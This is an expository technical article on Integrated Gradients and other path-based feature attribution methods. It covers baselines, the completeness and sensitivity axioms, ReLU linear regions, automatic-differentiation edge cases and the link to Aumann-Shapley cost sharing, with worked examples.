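# Completeness, sensitivity and the choice of baseline in path-based feature attribution

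## Attributions, baselines, paths and linear regions

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a trained machine-learning model. The model takes in many numbers, such as the pixel intensities of an image or the entries of a medical record, and outputs a score. An attribution method assigns each input a number for its share of that score. Engineers use these numbers to find out what a network relies on. For example, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) applied its method to a network that classifies questions by the type of answer they call for, and found that the word "charles" pushed the network towards "yes/no", a link no one would have intended.

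Three researchers then at Google developed Integrated Gradients (IG), the best known path-based method. Path-based methods move step by step from a reference input to the actual input and track how much each feature changes the output along the way.

### Model, gradient and baseline

Here, a model is a function $f$ that maps $n$ features $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ to one number. An image classifier with a thousand classes has a thousand outputs, so we pick the class to explain and use its score as $f$.

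The gradient of $f$ at $x$ is the list of its $n$ partial derivatives. Entry $i$, written $\partial f/\partial x_i$, is the rate at which the output changes as feature $i$ changes and the other features stay fixed. In a linear model $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where $w \cdot x$ stands for $w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n$, the gradient is the weight vector $w$ at every input. In a neural network, the gradient varies from input to input, and it describes how $f$ behaves only near the input where it is computed.

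An attribution is a list $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$ to the output at $x$. A contribution has to be measured relative to something, and path methods use a second input $x'$, called the baseline or reference point. The difference $x - x'$ is the displacement. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the baseline by the way people assign blame. People who blame an event on a cause have in mind how things would have gone without that cause, and the baseline represents its absence. They use an all-black image for image networks, and for text networks they replace each word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network) with a vector of zeros. Sarpong and Commey's survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), lists other common choices, including the average of the data, a random training example, and a blurred copy of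 the image.

Requiring attributions to add up to $f(x)$ itself, with no baseline, is incompatible with sensitivity, a requirement that ties a feature's attribution to its effect on the output. For example, if $f(x) = 5$ for every input, no feature has any effect, yet the attributions would have to add up to 5. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves the incompatibility in general.

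### From a path to an attribution

A path is a function $\gamma(t)$ that starts at the baseline, $\gamma(0) = x'$, and ends at the input, $\gamma(1) = x$. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, require it to be continuous and piecewise smooth, so it may have corners but no jumps. Let $s_i(t)$ be the value of the partial derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$ at the point $\gamma(t)$, and let $v_i(t)$ be the derivative of the path's $i$-th coordinate with respect to $t$. The path method that belongs to $\gamma$ gives feature $i$ the attribution

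$$A_i^{\gamma}(x, x') = \int_0^1 s_i(t) \, v_i(t) \, dt .$$

The factor $s_i(t)$ is the slope of the output in feature $i$ at the current point of the path, and $v_i(t)$ is the rate at which feature $i$ is changing there. Their product is the rate at which the movement of feature $i$ alone changes the output, and integrating it along the path gives the attribution for feature $i$. By the chain rule, the products for all the features sum to the total rate of change of $f$ along the path, so the attributions sum to $f(x) - f(x')$. This property is called completeness.

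IG is the path method for the straight line $\gamma(t) = x' + t(x - x')$. On a straight line feature $i$ moves at the constant speed $x_i - x_i'$, so that factor comes out of the integral:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x - x')\big) \, dt .$$

The integral for each feature runs over an interval of length one, so it equals the mean of that feature's slope along the line. The average gradient is the list of these means. IG is the average gradient times the displacement, feature by feature.

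The displacement turns a slope into an amount, so a steep slope over a tiny displacement yields little attribution. A feature with the same value in baseline and input therefore receives exactly zero, however strongly the model depends on it. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a medical model and a patient whose blood sugar reads 0. With a baseline of all zeros, IG attributes nothing to blood sugar, although such a level would be fatal.

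Attributions also depend on the path. For $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$, the gradient is $(x_2, x_1)$. With baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, IG follows the straight line through the points $(t,t)$, where both gradient entries equal $t$. Their mean over the path is 1/2, so IG gives $(1/2, 1/2)$. If the path instead raises $x_1$ first and then $x_2$, the slope in $x_1$ is 0 during the first step because $x_2$ is still 0, and the slope in $x_2$ is 1 during the second because $x_1$ is already 1. The attribution is then $(0, 1)$, and the opposite order gives $(1, 0)$. The entries of each attribution sum to 1, the change in the output.

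### Computing the integral

For a real network nobody works the integral out exactly. Sundararajan and colleagues replace it with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points on the line:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') \approx (x_i - x_i') \times \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big(x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')\Big).$$

In practice this means blending baseline and input in $m$ different proportions, taking the gradient at each blend, averaging the gradients and multiplying by the displacement. The network needs no modification. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation system because that network was highly nonlinear.

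For the product $x_1x_2$, the sum with $m$ steps gives each feature $(m+1)/(2m)$ instead of 1/2, which is 0.55 with ten steps, 0.525 with twenty and 0.505 with a hundred. The totals are then 1.10, 1.05 and 1.01, while the true change in output is 1. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend routinely comparing the total attribution with $f(x) - f(x')$ and using more steps if the gap is large. What counts as large is a matter of judgement, and *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* suggests measuring the gap against the size of the output. Errors in different features can cancel, so a correct total does not guarantee that every attribution is correct.

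### Monotone paths

A path is monotone if no feature both rises and falls along it. The straight line is monotone, and so are the two routes that change one feature at a time. Sundararajan and colleagues describe their paths as monotone but leave the condition out of their formal definition, as Lundstrom and colleagues point out.

Lundstrom and colleagues show the effect of this omission with $f = x_1x_2$ again, now with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,0)$. Their path runs up to $(0,1)$, across to $(1,1)$ and down to $(1,0)$. On the way up, $x_1$ is 0, so both attributions stay at 0. On the way across, $x_2$ is 1 and $x_1$ rises by 1, so the attribution to $x_1$ is 1. On the way down, $x_1$ is 1 and $x_2$ falls by 1, so the attribution to $x_2$ is −1. The result is $(1, -1)$, even though the output and $x_2$ are both 0 at each end of the path. A monotone path between these two points must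 keep $x_2$ at 0 throughout, and gives $(0, 0)$.

Such detours occur in practice when researchers attribute an output to units inside a network instead of to its inputs. While the input moves along a straight line, the activation of an internal unit may rise and then fall. Lundstrom and colleagues note that conductance, an established method for internal units, is a path method whose paths can be non-monotone in this way.

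### ReLU networks

Much of the argument about baselines concerns networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes $z$, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant (its bias), and outputs $\max(0, z)$. If $z$ is positive, the unit is "on" and outputs $z$ unchanged. Otherwise it is "off" and outputs zero. A ReLU network stacks layers of these units and ends with one more weighted sum.

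The function that such a network computes is continuous, because $\max(0, z)$ bends at zero but does not jump. It is also piecewise linear. While the pattern of on and off units stays fixed, every unit that is on passes its sum through unchanged and every unit that is off contributes nothing. The network is then a chain of weighted sums and constants, which simplifies to a single formula $w \cdot x + b$. The vector $w$ and the number $b$ combine weights and biases from all the layers, and they change when the pattern changes. Where one formula holds, the gradient is $w$, and $b$ does not affect it.

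The smallest interesting case is the one-unit function $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. Where $x_1 + x_2 < 1$, the unit is off, with $w = (0,0)$ and $b = 0$. Where $x_1 + x_2 > 1$, it is on, with $w = (1,1)$ and $b = -1$. The straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ crosses the border halfway, so the average gradient is $(1/2, 1/2)$. Both displacements are 1, so IG is also $(1/2, 1/2)$. In larger networks too, the average gradient is the average of the vectors $w$ along the line, each weighted by the fraction of the line on which it applies. The gradient does not exist at a border, but this does not affect the integral if the path crosses borders only at isolated points. If the path runs along a border, however, the formula has no gradient to integrate there.

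### Activation regions and linear regions

The input space of a ReLU network can be divided into activation regions or linear regions, and the two are often confused in the literature. An activation region is the set of all inputs that switch on the same units. A linear region is a maximal open connected set on which the network computes a single formula $w \cdot x + b$. Linear regions depend only on the function the network computes, whereas activation regions also depend on how the network is built.

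Activation regions are always convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two inputs in a region stays inside it. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove this layer by layer in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*. A first-layer unit is on where a weighted sum of the features exceeds a threshold. The inputs where it is on form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, and so do the inputs where it is off. The inputs that share a first-layer pattern therefore form an intersection of half-spaces, which is convex because any intersection of convex sets is convex. Within that intersection, the input to each second-layer unit is a single linear function of the original features, so the boundary between on and off is again flat. The same argument applies to each later layer.

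For an example small enough to check by hand, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, use a network with two hidden layers of three units and no biases. It computes

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(-x_2, \min(0, -x_1)).$$

The first layer puts out $h_1 = \max(0, x_1)$, $h_2 = \max(0, x_2)$ and $h_3 = \max(0, -x_2)$. The second layer applies the ReLU to $-h_1 + h_2 - h_3$, to $h_2$ and to $h_3$, and the output is the first of these results minus the second plus the third. Suppose that in both layers the first two units are on and the third is off. The first layer then requires $x_1 > 0$ and $x_2 > 0$. Under those conditions the first unit of the second layer receives $-x_1 + x_2$, so it is on only where $x_2 > x_1$. The activation region is the wedge $x_2 > x_1 > 0$, and the output there is $(-x_1 + x_2) - x_2 = -x_1$.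 Doing the same for the other patterns gives five activation regions with an interior:

| Activation region | Output | $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 < 0,\ x_2 > 0$ | $0$ | $(0, 0)$ |
| $x_2 > x_1 > 0$ | $-x_1$ | $(-1, 0)$ |
| $x_1 > x_2 > 0$ | $-x_2$ | $(0, -1)$ |
| $x_1 > 0,\ x_2 < 0$ | $-x_2$ | $(0, -1)$ |
| $x_1 < 0,\ x_2 < 0$ | $-x_2$ | $(0, -1)$ |

The last three compute the same formula and border on one another, so they merge into one linear region. The network therefore has three linear regions. The merged region is not convex. The points $(-3, -1)$ and $(3, 2)$ are both in it, but the middle third of the segment between them runs through the other two regions. Two inputs can thus share a linear region while the straight path between them leaves it, which cannot happen with two inputs in the same activation region.

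Hanin and Rolnick show that every linear region is a union of activation regions, apart from its borders. A linear region can contain several activation regions when a whole layer switches off, or when neighbouring activation regions compute the same formula. For typical weights, most activation regions lie in different linear regions, so the numbers of each are close. However, Stargalla and colleagues find six non-equivalent definitions of a linear region in use, including the open connected region, and trace several small errors in published work to confusion between them.

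Hanin and Rolnick trained a 96-unit network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and counted the activation regions along straight lines through the origin and a digit. They found roughly as many regions as units. With raw pixel values, the origin is the all-black image, so the IG path from a black baseline to a digit is a segment of such a line, and the average gradient along it may well mix dozens of different vectors $w$.

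### The choice that is left to the user

The IG formula allows any baseline $x'$ in the input space, and the attributions always sum to $f(x) - f(x')$. For $f = x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$, Sarpong and Commey compare the baseline $(0,0)$, which gives $(1/2, 1/2)$, with the baseline $(1,0)$, which gives $(0, 1)$. They regard both as valid. The first explains the change from neither feature to both, and the second explains the change in $x_2$ when $x_1$ is already present.

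That is a fair reading if the user knows which comparison they want. Often they do not, and they need another reason to prefer one baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that has a score close to zero and carries no signal of its own. A stricter requirement may follow from *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, in which Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) want an attribution to stay the same throughout a linear region, a property they call weak dependence. If that requirement is sound, the region the baseline lies in could matter.

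## Completeness and the two sensitivity axioms

Much of the appeal of path methods comes from the axioms they satisfy, which are properties that researchers think any acceptable attribution should have. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because experiments had not settled which method was right. They found no way to tell whether an attribution looked wrong because the method was at fault, because the network relied on odd features, or because the test involved altered images unlike anything in the training data.

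Three of their axioms matter most for the choice of baseline. Write $A_i(x, x')$ for the attribution of feature $i$ at input $x$ with baseline $x'$. Completeness requires that for every input and baseline

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i(x, x') = f(x) - f(x').$$

This is the sum form. A looser, recoverable form requires only that one can compute $f(x) - f(x')$ from the attributions, $x$, and $x'$.

Sensitivity(a) requires that $A_i(x, x') \neq 0$ whenever $x$ and $x'$ differ only in feature $i$ and $f(x) \neq f(x')$.

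Sensitivity(b), also known as dummy, requires that $A_i(x, x') = 0$ if $f$ does not depend on feature $i$. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, explain that $f$ does not depend on feature $i$ when changing that feature alone never changes the output, whatever values the other features take.

Both sensitivity axioms are weak. Sensitivity(a) applies only when the input and baseline differ in exactly one feature, and an image usually differs from its baseline in thousands of pixels. Sensitivity(b) requires zero attribution for any feature the function ignores, but a feature may also receive zero when the function depends on it. The patient whose blood sugar reading is 0 gets no attribution for it under a zero baseline, and this violates neither axiom.

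Completeness constrains every attribution, however many features differ between the input and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it most useful when people use the score as a quantity, for example when a model estimates an insurance premium from credit data. If the baseline's score is close to zero, the attributions sum to roughly the output itself, and people can interpret them without mentioning the baseline.

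### Why the attributions add up

Suppose for now that $f$ has continuous partial derivatives and that the path $\gamma$ is smooth, and write $g(t) = f(\gamma(t))$ for the output along the path. By the chain rule, $g'(t)$ is the sum over the features of slope times speed, $s_i(t)\, v_i(t)$. Integrating from 0 to 1 yields

$$f(x) - f(x') = \int_0^1 g'(t)\, dt = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \int_0^1 s_i(t)\, v_i(t)\, dt = \sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i^{\gamma}(x, x').$$

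This is the fundamental theorem for line integrals, with the integral split by feature. If the path has corners, the same argument applies to each smooth piece, and the outputs at the corners cancel when the pieces are added. The proof doesn't require the path to be straight or monotone, so a path with detours also satisfies completeness.

Sensitivity(b) holds because, if $f$ does not depend on feature $i$, $s_i(t) = 0$ along the whole path and its integral is also zero.

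Some users average IG over many baselines. By completeness, each set of attributions sums to $f(x)$ minus the output at its baseline, so the averaged attributions sum to $f(x)$ minus the mean output over the baselines. Lundstrom and colleagues use this as the version of completeness for a distribution of baselines.

### Saturation

Sundararajan and colleagues motivate Sensitivity(a) with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

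$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x).$$

The unit is on for $x < 1$, where $f(x) = x$, and off for $x > 1$, where $f(x) = 1$. Between baseline 0 and input 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and the only feature must account for the rise. But the gradient at the input is 0, and so is its product with the displacement. An attribution based on the gradient at the input therefore violates Sensitivity(a).

IG averages the gradient over the whole path. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average gradient is 1/2. The displacement is 2, so the attribution is $2 \times 1/2 = 1$, the full change in output. Moving the input to 10 lowers the average gradient to 1/10 and raises the displacement to 10, so the attribution is still 1.

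This flattening is called saturation. The feature changed the output between the baseline and the input, but at the input the output no longer responds to it. Sundararajan and colleagues report that, as a result, gradients at the input highlight irrelevant features in real images. Two older methods, deconvolutional networks and guided back-propagation, have the same weakness. They trace the output back through the network, but pass a signal through a ReLU only if that unit is on at the input. In the example, the unit is off at $x = 2$, so no signal reaches the feature.

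IG avoids the saturation problem only if the path includes the region where the output changes. With a baseline of 1.5 instead of 0, the whole path lies in the flat region and IG gives 0. This violates no axiom, because $f(1.5) = f(2) = 1$, so there is no change in output to attribute.

### From completeness to Sensitivity(a)

Sundararajan and colleagues state that completeness implies Sensitivity(a). They argue that if the input and baseline differ in only one feature, completeness assigns the entire change in output to that feature. But completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions, so we also need to know that the unchanged features receive zero attribution.

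IG gives zero attribution to features that have the same value in the input and the baseline, because their displacement is zero. The same holds on every monotone path, because a feature that starts and ends at the same value and never both rises and falls must stay constant. Its speed $v_j(t)$ is then 0, and so is its attribution. By completeness, the one feature that changed receives all of $f(x) - f(x')$, which is not zero.

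Completeness alone does not guarantee either sensitivity axiom. For example, a rule could always credit feature 1 with the whole difference $f(x) - f(x')$ and give every other feature zero. This rule satisfies completeness because its attributions always sum to that difference. But for $f(x_1, x_2) = x_2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(0,1)$, it returns $(1, 0)$. This violates both axioms, since only feature 2 differs from the baseline and $f$ depends only on feature 2.

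One might hope that adding Sensitivity(b) would close the gap, but it does not. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that completeness fails to imply Sensitivity(a) even for path methods, if their paths need not be monotone. The detour from the previous section, which runs from $(0,0)$ up to $(0,1)$, across to $(1,1)$ and down to $(1,0)$, gives a concrete case with the function

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1(1 - x_2).$$

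The output is 0 at the baseline $(0,0)$ and 1 at the input $(1,0)$. While $x_2$ rises from 0 to 1, $x_1$ is 0, so the slope in $x_2$, which is $-x_1$, is 0. While $x_1$ rises from 0 to 1, $x_2$ is 1, so the slope in $x_1$, which is $1 - x_2$, is also 0. While $x_2$ falls back to 0, the slope in $x_2$ is $-1$, which contributes $+1$ to its attribution. The attribution is therefore $(0, 1)$, which gives all the credit to $x_2$ even though only $x_1$ differs between the baseline and the input. Like any path method, this one satisfies completeness and Sensitivity(b).

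The correction does not affect IG, but it matters for conductance, where an internal unit with the same activation at baseline and input may still receive credit.

The two sensitivity axioms do not imply completeness either. Doubling every IG attribution preserves both axioms, because zero attributions stay zero and non-zero ones stay non-zero, but the attributions then sum to twice the change in output.

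### What the proof needs from the function

The proof of completeness assumed continuous partial derivatives, which a ReLU network lacks. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore require only that $f$ be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere (everywhere except on a set of zero volume). Lerma and Lucas (2021) show in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that this condition is too weak, for two unrelated reasons.

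A continuous function can rise even if its slope is 0 almost everywhere. Cantor's staircase rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$. It is constant at 1/2 on the middle third of the interval, at 1/4 and 3/4 on the middle thirds of the two remaining pieces, and so on without end. The flat stretches have a total length of $1/3 + 2/9 + 4/27 + \dots = 1$, so the slope is 0 almost everywhere. IG from 0 to 1 would therefore be 0, although the output rises by 1.

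A ReLU network cannot compute such a function, because it has finitely many gradient vectors $w$ and so its steepness has an upper limit. Lerma and Lucas therefore require $f$ to be Lipschitz continuous, which means there is a constant $K$ such that the outputs at two inputs never differ by more than $K$ times the distance between the inputs.

The other problem does affect networks. "Almost everywhere" refers to volume in the input space, and a path has no volume. For example, a line in the plane has zero area, so a function can be differentiable almost everywhere in the plane and still have no gradient at any point on the line that IG follows.

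Lerma and Lucas give the example $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$. Its gradient is $(1, 0)$ where $x_1 > x_2$ and $(0, 1)$ where $x_2 > x_1$. On the diagonal $x_1 = x_2$, the partial derivatives do not exist. For example, raising $x_1$ slightly raises the output by the same amount, but lowering it changes nothing, because $x_2$ is then the maximum. The straight path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ lies entirely on this diagonal. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn conclude that IG does not exist for this combination of function, baseline and input, and they state their axioms only for combinations where it does.

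### One function, several attributions

Software computes gradients by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to each operation in the network. It therefore needs a value for the derivative of the ReLU at exactly 0, even though that derivative does not exist. The three main libraries, TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX, all use 0, according to *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues, 2021).

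There are two natural ways to build the maximum from a ReLU:

$$\max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \max(0, x_1 - x_2) = x_1 + \max(0, x_2 - x_1).$$

The ReLU's input is 0 everywhere on the diagonal, and the software takes its derivative there to be 0. In the version that starts with $x_2$, only the term $x_2$ then contributes to the gradient, so the gradient is $(0, 1)$ at every step and IG is $(0, 1)$. In the version that starts with $x_1$, IG is $(1, 0)$. A network that averages the two formulas still computes the same function, but its IG is $(1/2, 1/2)$.

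Bertoin and colleagues also describe a way to rewrite the ReLU that leaves its values unchanged but makes the software return any chosen number $s$ as its derivative at 0. Using this ReLU in the version that starts with $x_2$ gives the attribution $(s, 1 - s)$, which is $(3, -2)$ when $s = 3$.

Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks computing the same function receive the same attributions, and argue that path methods comply because gradients do not depend on how the network is built. This holds where the gradient exists, but there is no gradient on the diagonal, and the number the software substitutes there does depend on how the network is built.

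All these attributions sum to 1, the true change in output. Bolte and Pauwels (2019), in *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning*, prove that for a broad class of functions that includes ReLU networks, the vectors that automatic differentiation produces integrate to $f(x) - f(x')$ along any straight segment, even one that runs along a bend. In the example the path moves in the direction $(1, 1)$, so the output changes at the rate $s + (1 - s) = 1$ whatever $s$ is. The bend makes the division between features arbitrary without changing the total. The routine check on IG, which compares the sum of the attributions with $f(x) - f(x')$, therefore cannot detect the problem, and taking more steps does not reveal it either.

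Sensitivity(a) survives as well, since a single moving feature receives the whole total. Sensitivity(b) does not. Consider a network that computes

$$x_1 + \max(0, x_1 - x_2) - \max(0, x_2 - x_1) - (x_1 - x_2).$$

The last three terms cancel for all inputs, so the function is just $x_1$. On the diagonal, however, the software sets the derivative of both ReLUs to 0, so it computes the gradient of $x_1 - (x_1 - x_2)$, which is $(0, 1)$. IG computed this way from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ attributes the whole change to $x_2$, a feature on which the function does not depend. Here the function is differentiable everywhere, and the correct IG is $(1, 0)$.

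Smoothing the network does not give a unique answer on the bend either. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn replace each ReLU with the softplus function $\ln(1 + e^{\alpha z})/\alpha$, which approaches $\max(0, z)$ as $\alpha$ grows. Its derivative at 0 is 1/2, so both versions of the maximum give $(1/2, 1/2)$. But applying the ReLU twice is the same as applying it once, and if the version that starts with $x_2$ is written with two ReLUs, smoothing it gives $(1/3, 2/3)$ for every $\alpha$.

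### Paths that avoid the problem

Lerma and Lucas repair the theorem by requiring $f$ to be differentiable at $\gamma(t)$ for almost every $t$ between 0 and 1. If $f$ is also Lipschitz continuous and $\gamma$ is smooth, the attributions sum to $f(x) - f(x')$. The proof again uses $g(t) = f(\gamma(t))$, which is Lipschitz because $f$ and $\gamma$ are, so the integral of $g'$ from 0 to 1 equals $g(1) - g(0)$. The added condition lets the chain rule split $g'(t)$ among the features for almost every $t$. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn need essentially the same condition to prove that IG for the softplus network converges to IG for the ReLU network.

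For IG on a ReLU network, it is enough to check that the baseline or the input lies off every hyperplane that contains a border between activation regions. There are finitely many of these hyperplanes, which are flat sets such as the line $x_1 = x_2$ in the plane. A straight path that shares more than one point with a hyperplane lies entirely inside it, so a path that passes the test meets the borders at finitely many points at most. Everywhere else on the path, the software returns the true gradient. The test also covers the disguised version of $x_1$, because its units switch between active and inactive on the diagonal even though its output does not bend there.

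Isolated crossings cause little error. In the saturation example with ten steps, the fifth sample falls on the bend at $x = 1$. The sum is 0.8 if the ReLU has derivative 0 there and 1 if it has derivative 1. With a hundred steps, the difference between the two sums shrinks from 0.2 to 0.02.

Exact zeros are more common than the theory suggests, because computers round numbers. Bertoin and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of random weights for a network with three hidden layers of 256 units and ran each on the MNIST digits. Changing the ReLU's derivative at 0 from 0 to 1 altered the gradient with respect to the weights on at least some of the data for every set of weights in 16-bit arithmetic, for 40% in the usual 32-bit arithmetic, and for none in 64-bit. But most of these zeros arise by chance because the test covers so many units and images, and IG goes badly wrong only if a unit stays at zero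 along a stretch of the path.

An exact tie can cause that at any precision. Many image networks contain max-pooling layers, which keep the largest of several neighbouring values. These values may be equal in an evenly coloured part of an image, and they can stay equal along the whole path from an all-black baseline because the pixels there brighten at the same rate.

Moving the baseline off the diagonal makes IG well defined, but it does not settle which feature should get the credit. For the maximum at input $(1,1)$, the baseline $(0.1, 0)$ gives $(0.9, 0)$ and the baseline $(0, 0.1)$ gives $(0, 0.9)$. Both results are exact and satisfy all three axioms. Moving the input can cause the same kind of jump. Lundstrom and colleagues show that for $|x_1 - x_2|$ with baseline $(0,0)$, an arbitrarily small step across the diagonal near $(1,1)$ changes the attribution of $x_1$ by 2. The condition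 on the path rules out very few baselines, and two baselines that satisfy it can be almost identical and still credit different features.

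## The cost-sharing axioms and what they single out

All monotone path methods satisfy completeness and both sensitivity axioms, so these axioms don't justify choosing the straight line over any other monotone path. Sundararajan and colleagues found further axioms in economics, where researchers had long studied how to divide a shared cost among the people who cause it. They used a theorem from that literature to argue that IG is special among attribution methods. Their argument had gaps, which later work has closed by adding axioms.

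### Dividing a joint cost

Suppose two departments share a telephone system. Department 1 demands $x_1$ hours of calls, department 2 demands $x_2$, and a function $f(x_1, x_2)$ gives the total bill. A cost-sharing method divides the bill between them.

One option is to charge every hour at marginal cost, the amount one more hour would add to the bill at current demand. Suppose the bill for $s = x_1 + x_2$ total hours is $3s - s^2/100$, for $s$ up to 150. If the departments demand 40 and 60 hours, the bill is 200. The marginal cost is $3 - s/50$, which is 1 at $s = 100$, so a price of 1 per hour brings in only 100. It falls short because the earlier hours added more to the bill than the last one.

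Aumann–Shapley pricing charges the average marginal cost as all demands grow in proportion from zero to their actual levels. In the example, marginal cost falls steadily from 3 to 1, so the price is 2. The departments pay 80 and 120, which covers the bill. In general, agent $i$ pays

$$x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(t x)\, dt .$$

The formula comes from Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley's 1974 book *Values of Non-Atomic Games*, on games with so many players that no single one matters. Applied to costs, the idea is to treat every small unit of demand as a player and let the units arrive in random order. Once a fraction $t$ of all the units has arrived, about the same fraction of each agent's units has arrived too. The next unit therefore adds the marginal cost at the point $tx$, and averaging over arrival times gives the integral. In *Potential, Consistency, and Cost Allocation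 Prices*, McLean, Pazgal and Sharkey (2004) credit Billera, Heath and Raanan with turning this theory into a pricing method, citing their 1978 paper on internal telephone billing rates.

With the baseline at zero, the Aumann–Shapley charge is exactly IG:

| Cost sharing | Feature attribution |
|---|---|
| Demand of agent $i$ | Value of feature $i$ |
| Joint cost | Output of the model |
| Zero demand | Baseline |
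| Aumann–Shapley price for agent $i$ | Entry $i$ of the average gradient |
| Cost share of agent $i$ | Attribution of feature $i$ |

Marginal-cost pricing recovers only half the total cost because it uses the derivative only at the end of the path. The gradient at the input misses the change in a saturated network's output for the same reason.

### Four further axioms

Write $A(x, x', f)$ for the list of attributions, now with the function included.

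Linearity requires that $A(x, x', \alpha f + \beta g) = \alpha A(x, x', f) + \beta A(x, x', g)$ for any numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$. With baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, IG gives $(1/2, 1/2)$ for $x_1x_2$ and $(1, 0)$ for $x_1$, so it must give $(2, 1)$ for $2x_1x_2 + x_1$.

Implementation invariance requires equal attributions for networks that compute the same function, such as one that computes $2x_1$ and one that computes $x_1 + x_1$. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that training may produce different weights for the same function, depending on the initial weights. Two older methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, violate the axiom because they pass finite differences back through the layers instead of gradients. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, call the axiom pointless if attribution methods are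 defined on functions. It constrains only algorithms that operate on the network itself, such as the software that produced different attributions for two versions of the maximum.

Symmetry preservation requires two features to receive equal attributions if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. For $x_1x_2$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, IG satisfies this by attributing $1/2$ to each feature. The path that raises $x_1$ first violates it because it gives attributions of $(0, 1)$.

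Affine scale invariance requires that a change of units not alter the attributions. If $T$ replaces $x_i$ by $cx_i + d$, with $c \neq 0$, and leaves the other features unchanged, then $A(x, x', f)$ must equal $A(T(x), T(x'), f \circ T^{-1})$, where $f \circ T^{-1}$ is the model rewritten to accept the new units. For example, if a model's output rises by 0.5 per degree Fahrenheit, then going from 32°F to 212°F contributes $180 \times 0.5 = 90$. In Celsius the slope is 0.9 and the change is 100 degrees, which again gives 90.

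### Friedman's theorem

Friedman (2004), in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, proves that a cost-sharing method satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy exactly when it is a weighted average of monotone path methods. The theorem assumes that zero demand costs nothing, that the cost function is continuously differentiable, that cost never falls when a demand rises, and that no agent pays a negative share. The average may run over infinitely many paths, as Friedman notes in an earlier working paper. The weights may depend on the demands but not on the cost function.

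Friedman's paper considers three common methods of this kind. Aumann–Shapley follows the straight line. Shapley–Shubik lets the agents arrive one at a time, each with its whole demand, and averages over all possible orders. The serial cost method raises all demands at the same speed and stops each one when it reaches its actual level. For the cost $x_1^2x_2$ and demands $(1, 3)$, the total is 3, and the three methods divide it as follows:

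| Method | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Aumann–Shapley | 2 | 1 |
| Shapley–Shubik | 3/2 | 3/2 |
| Serial cost | 2/3 | 7/3 |

The serial path first runs from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, which contributes $(2/3, 1/3)$. Agent 2's demand then rises alone from 1 to 3, which adds 2 to agent 2's share. All three divisions satisfy the axioms in Friedman's theorem, so those axioms leave a wide choice.

### Why the theorem does not carry over to networks

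Sundararajan and colleagues cite Friedman for the claim that path methods are the only attribution methods that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. They give no separate proof and remark only that cost sharing corresponds to attribution with the baseline fixed at zero.

The claim as written is false because averages of path methods satisfy the same axioms. Janzing and colleagues restate it in terms of averages, which matches Friedman's theorem more closely. But Lundstrom and colleagues found a deeper problem, which is that networks can violate the theorem's assumptions about cost functions. A network's output can fall when a feature rises, its output at the baseline need not be zero, and a ReLU network is not continuously differentiable. Attributions must also be allowed to be negative, because completeness sometimes requires them to add up to a negative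 number.

This last difference breaks the argument. Friedman's ban on negative shares excludes paths with detours, but allowing negative attributions lets them back in. The path from $(0,0)$ through $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ to $(1,0)$, which gave $(1, -1)$ for $x_1x_2$, satisfies all four axioms. Yet it is not an average of monotone path methods. On the unit square, $x_1x_2$ never decreases when a feature rises, so every monotone path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$ gives attributions of zero or more, and so does every average of such paths.

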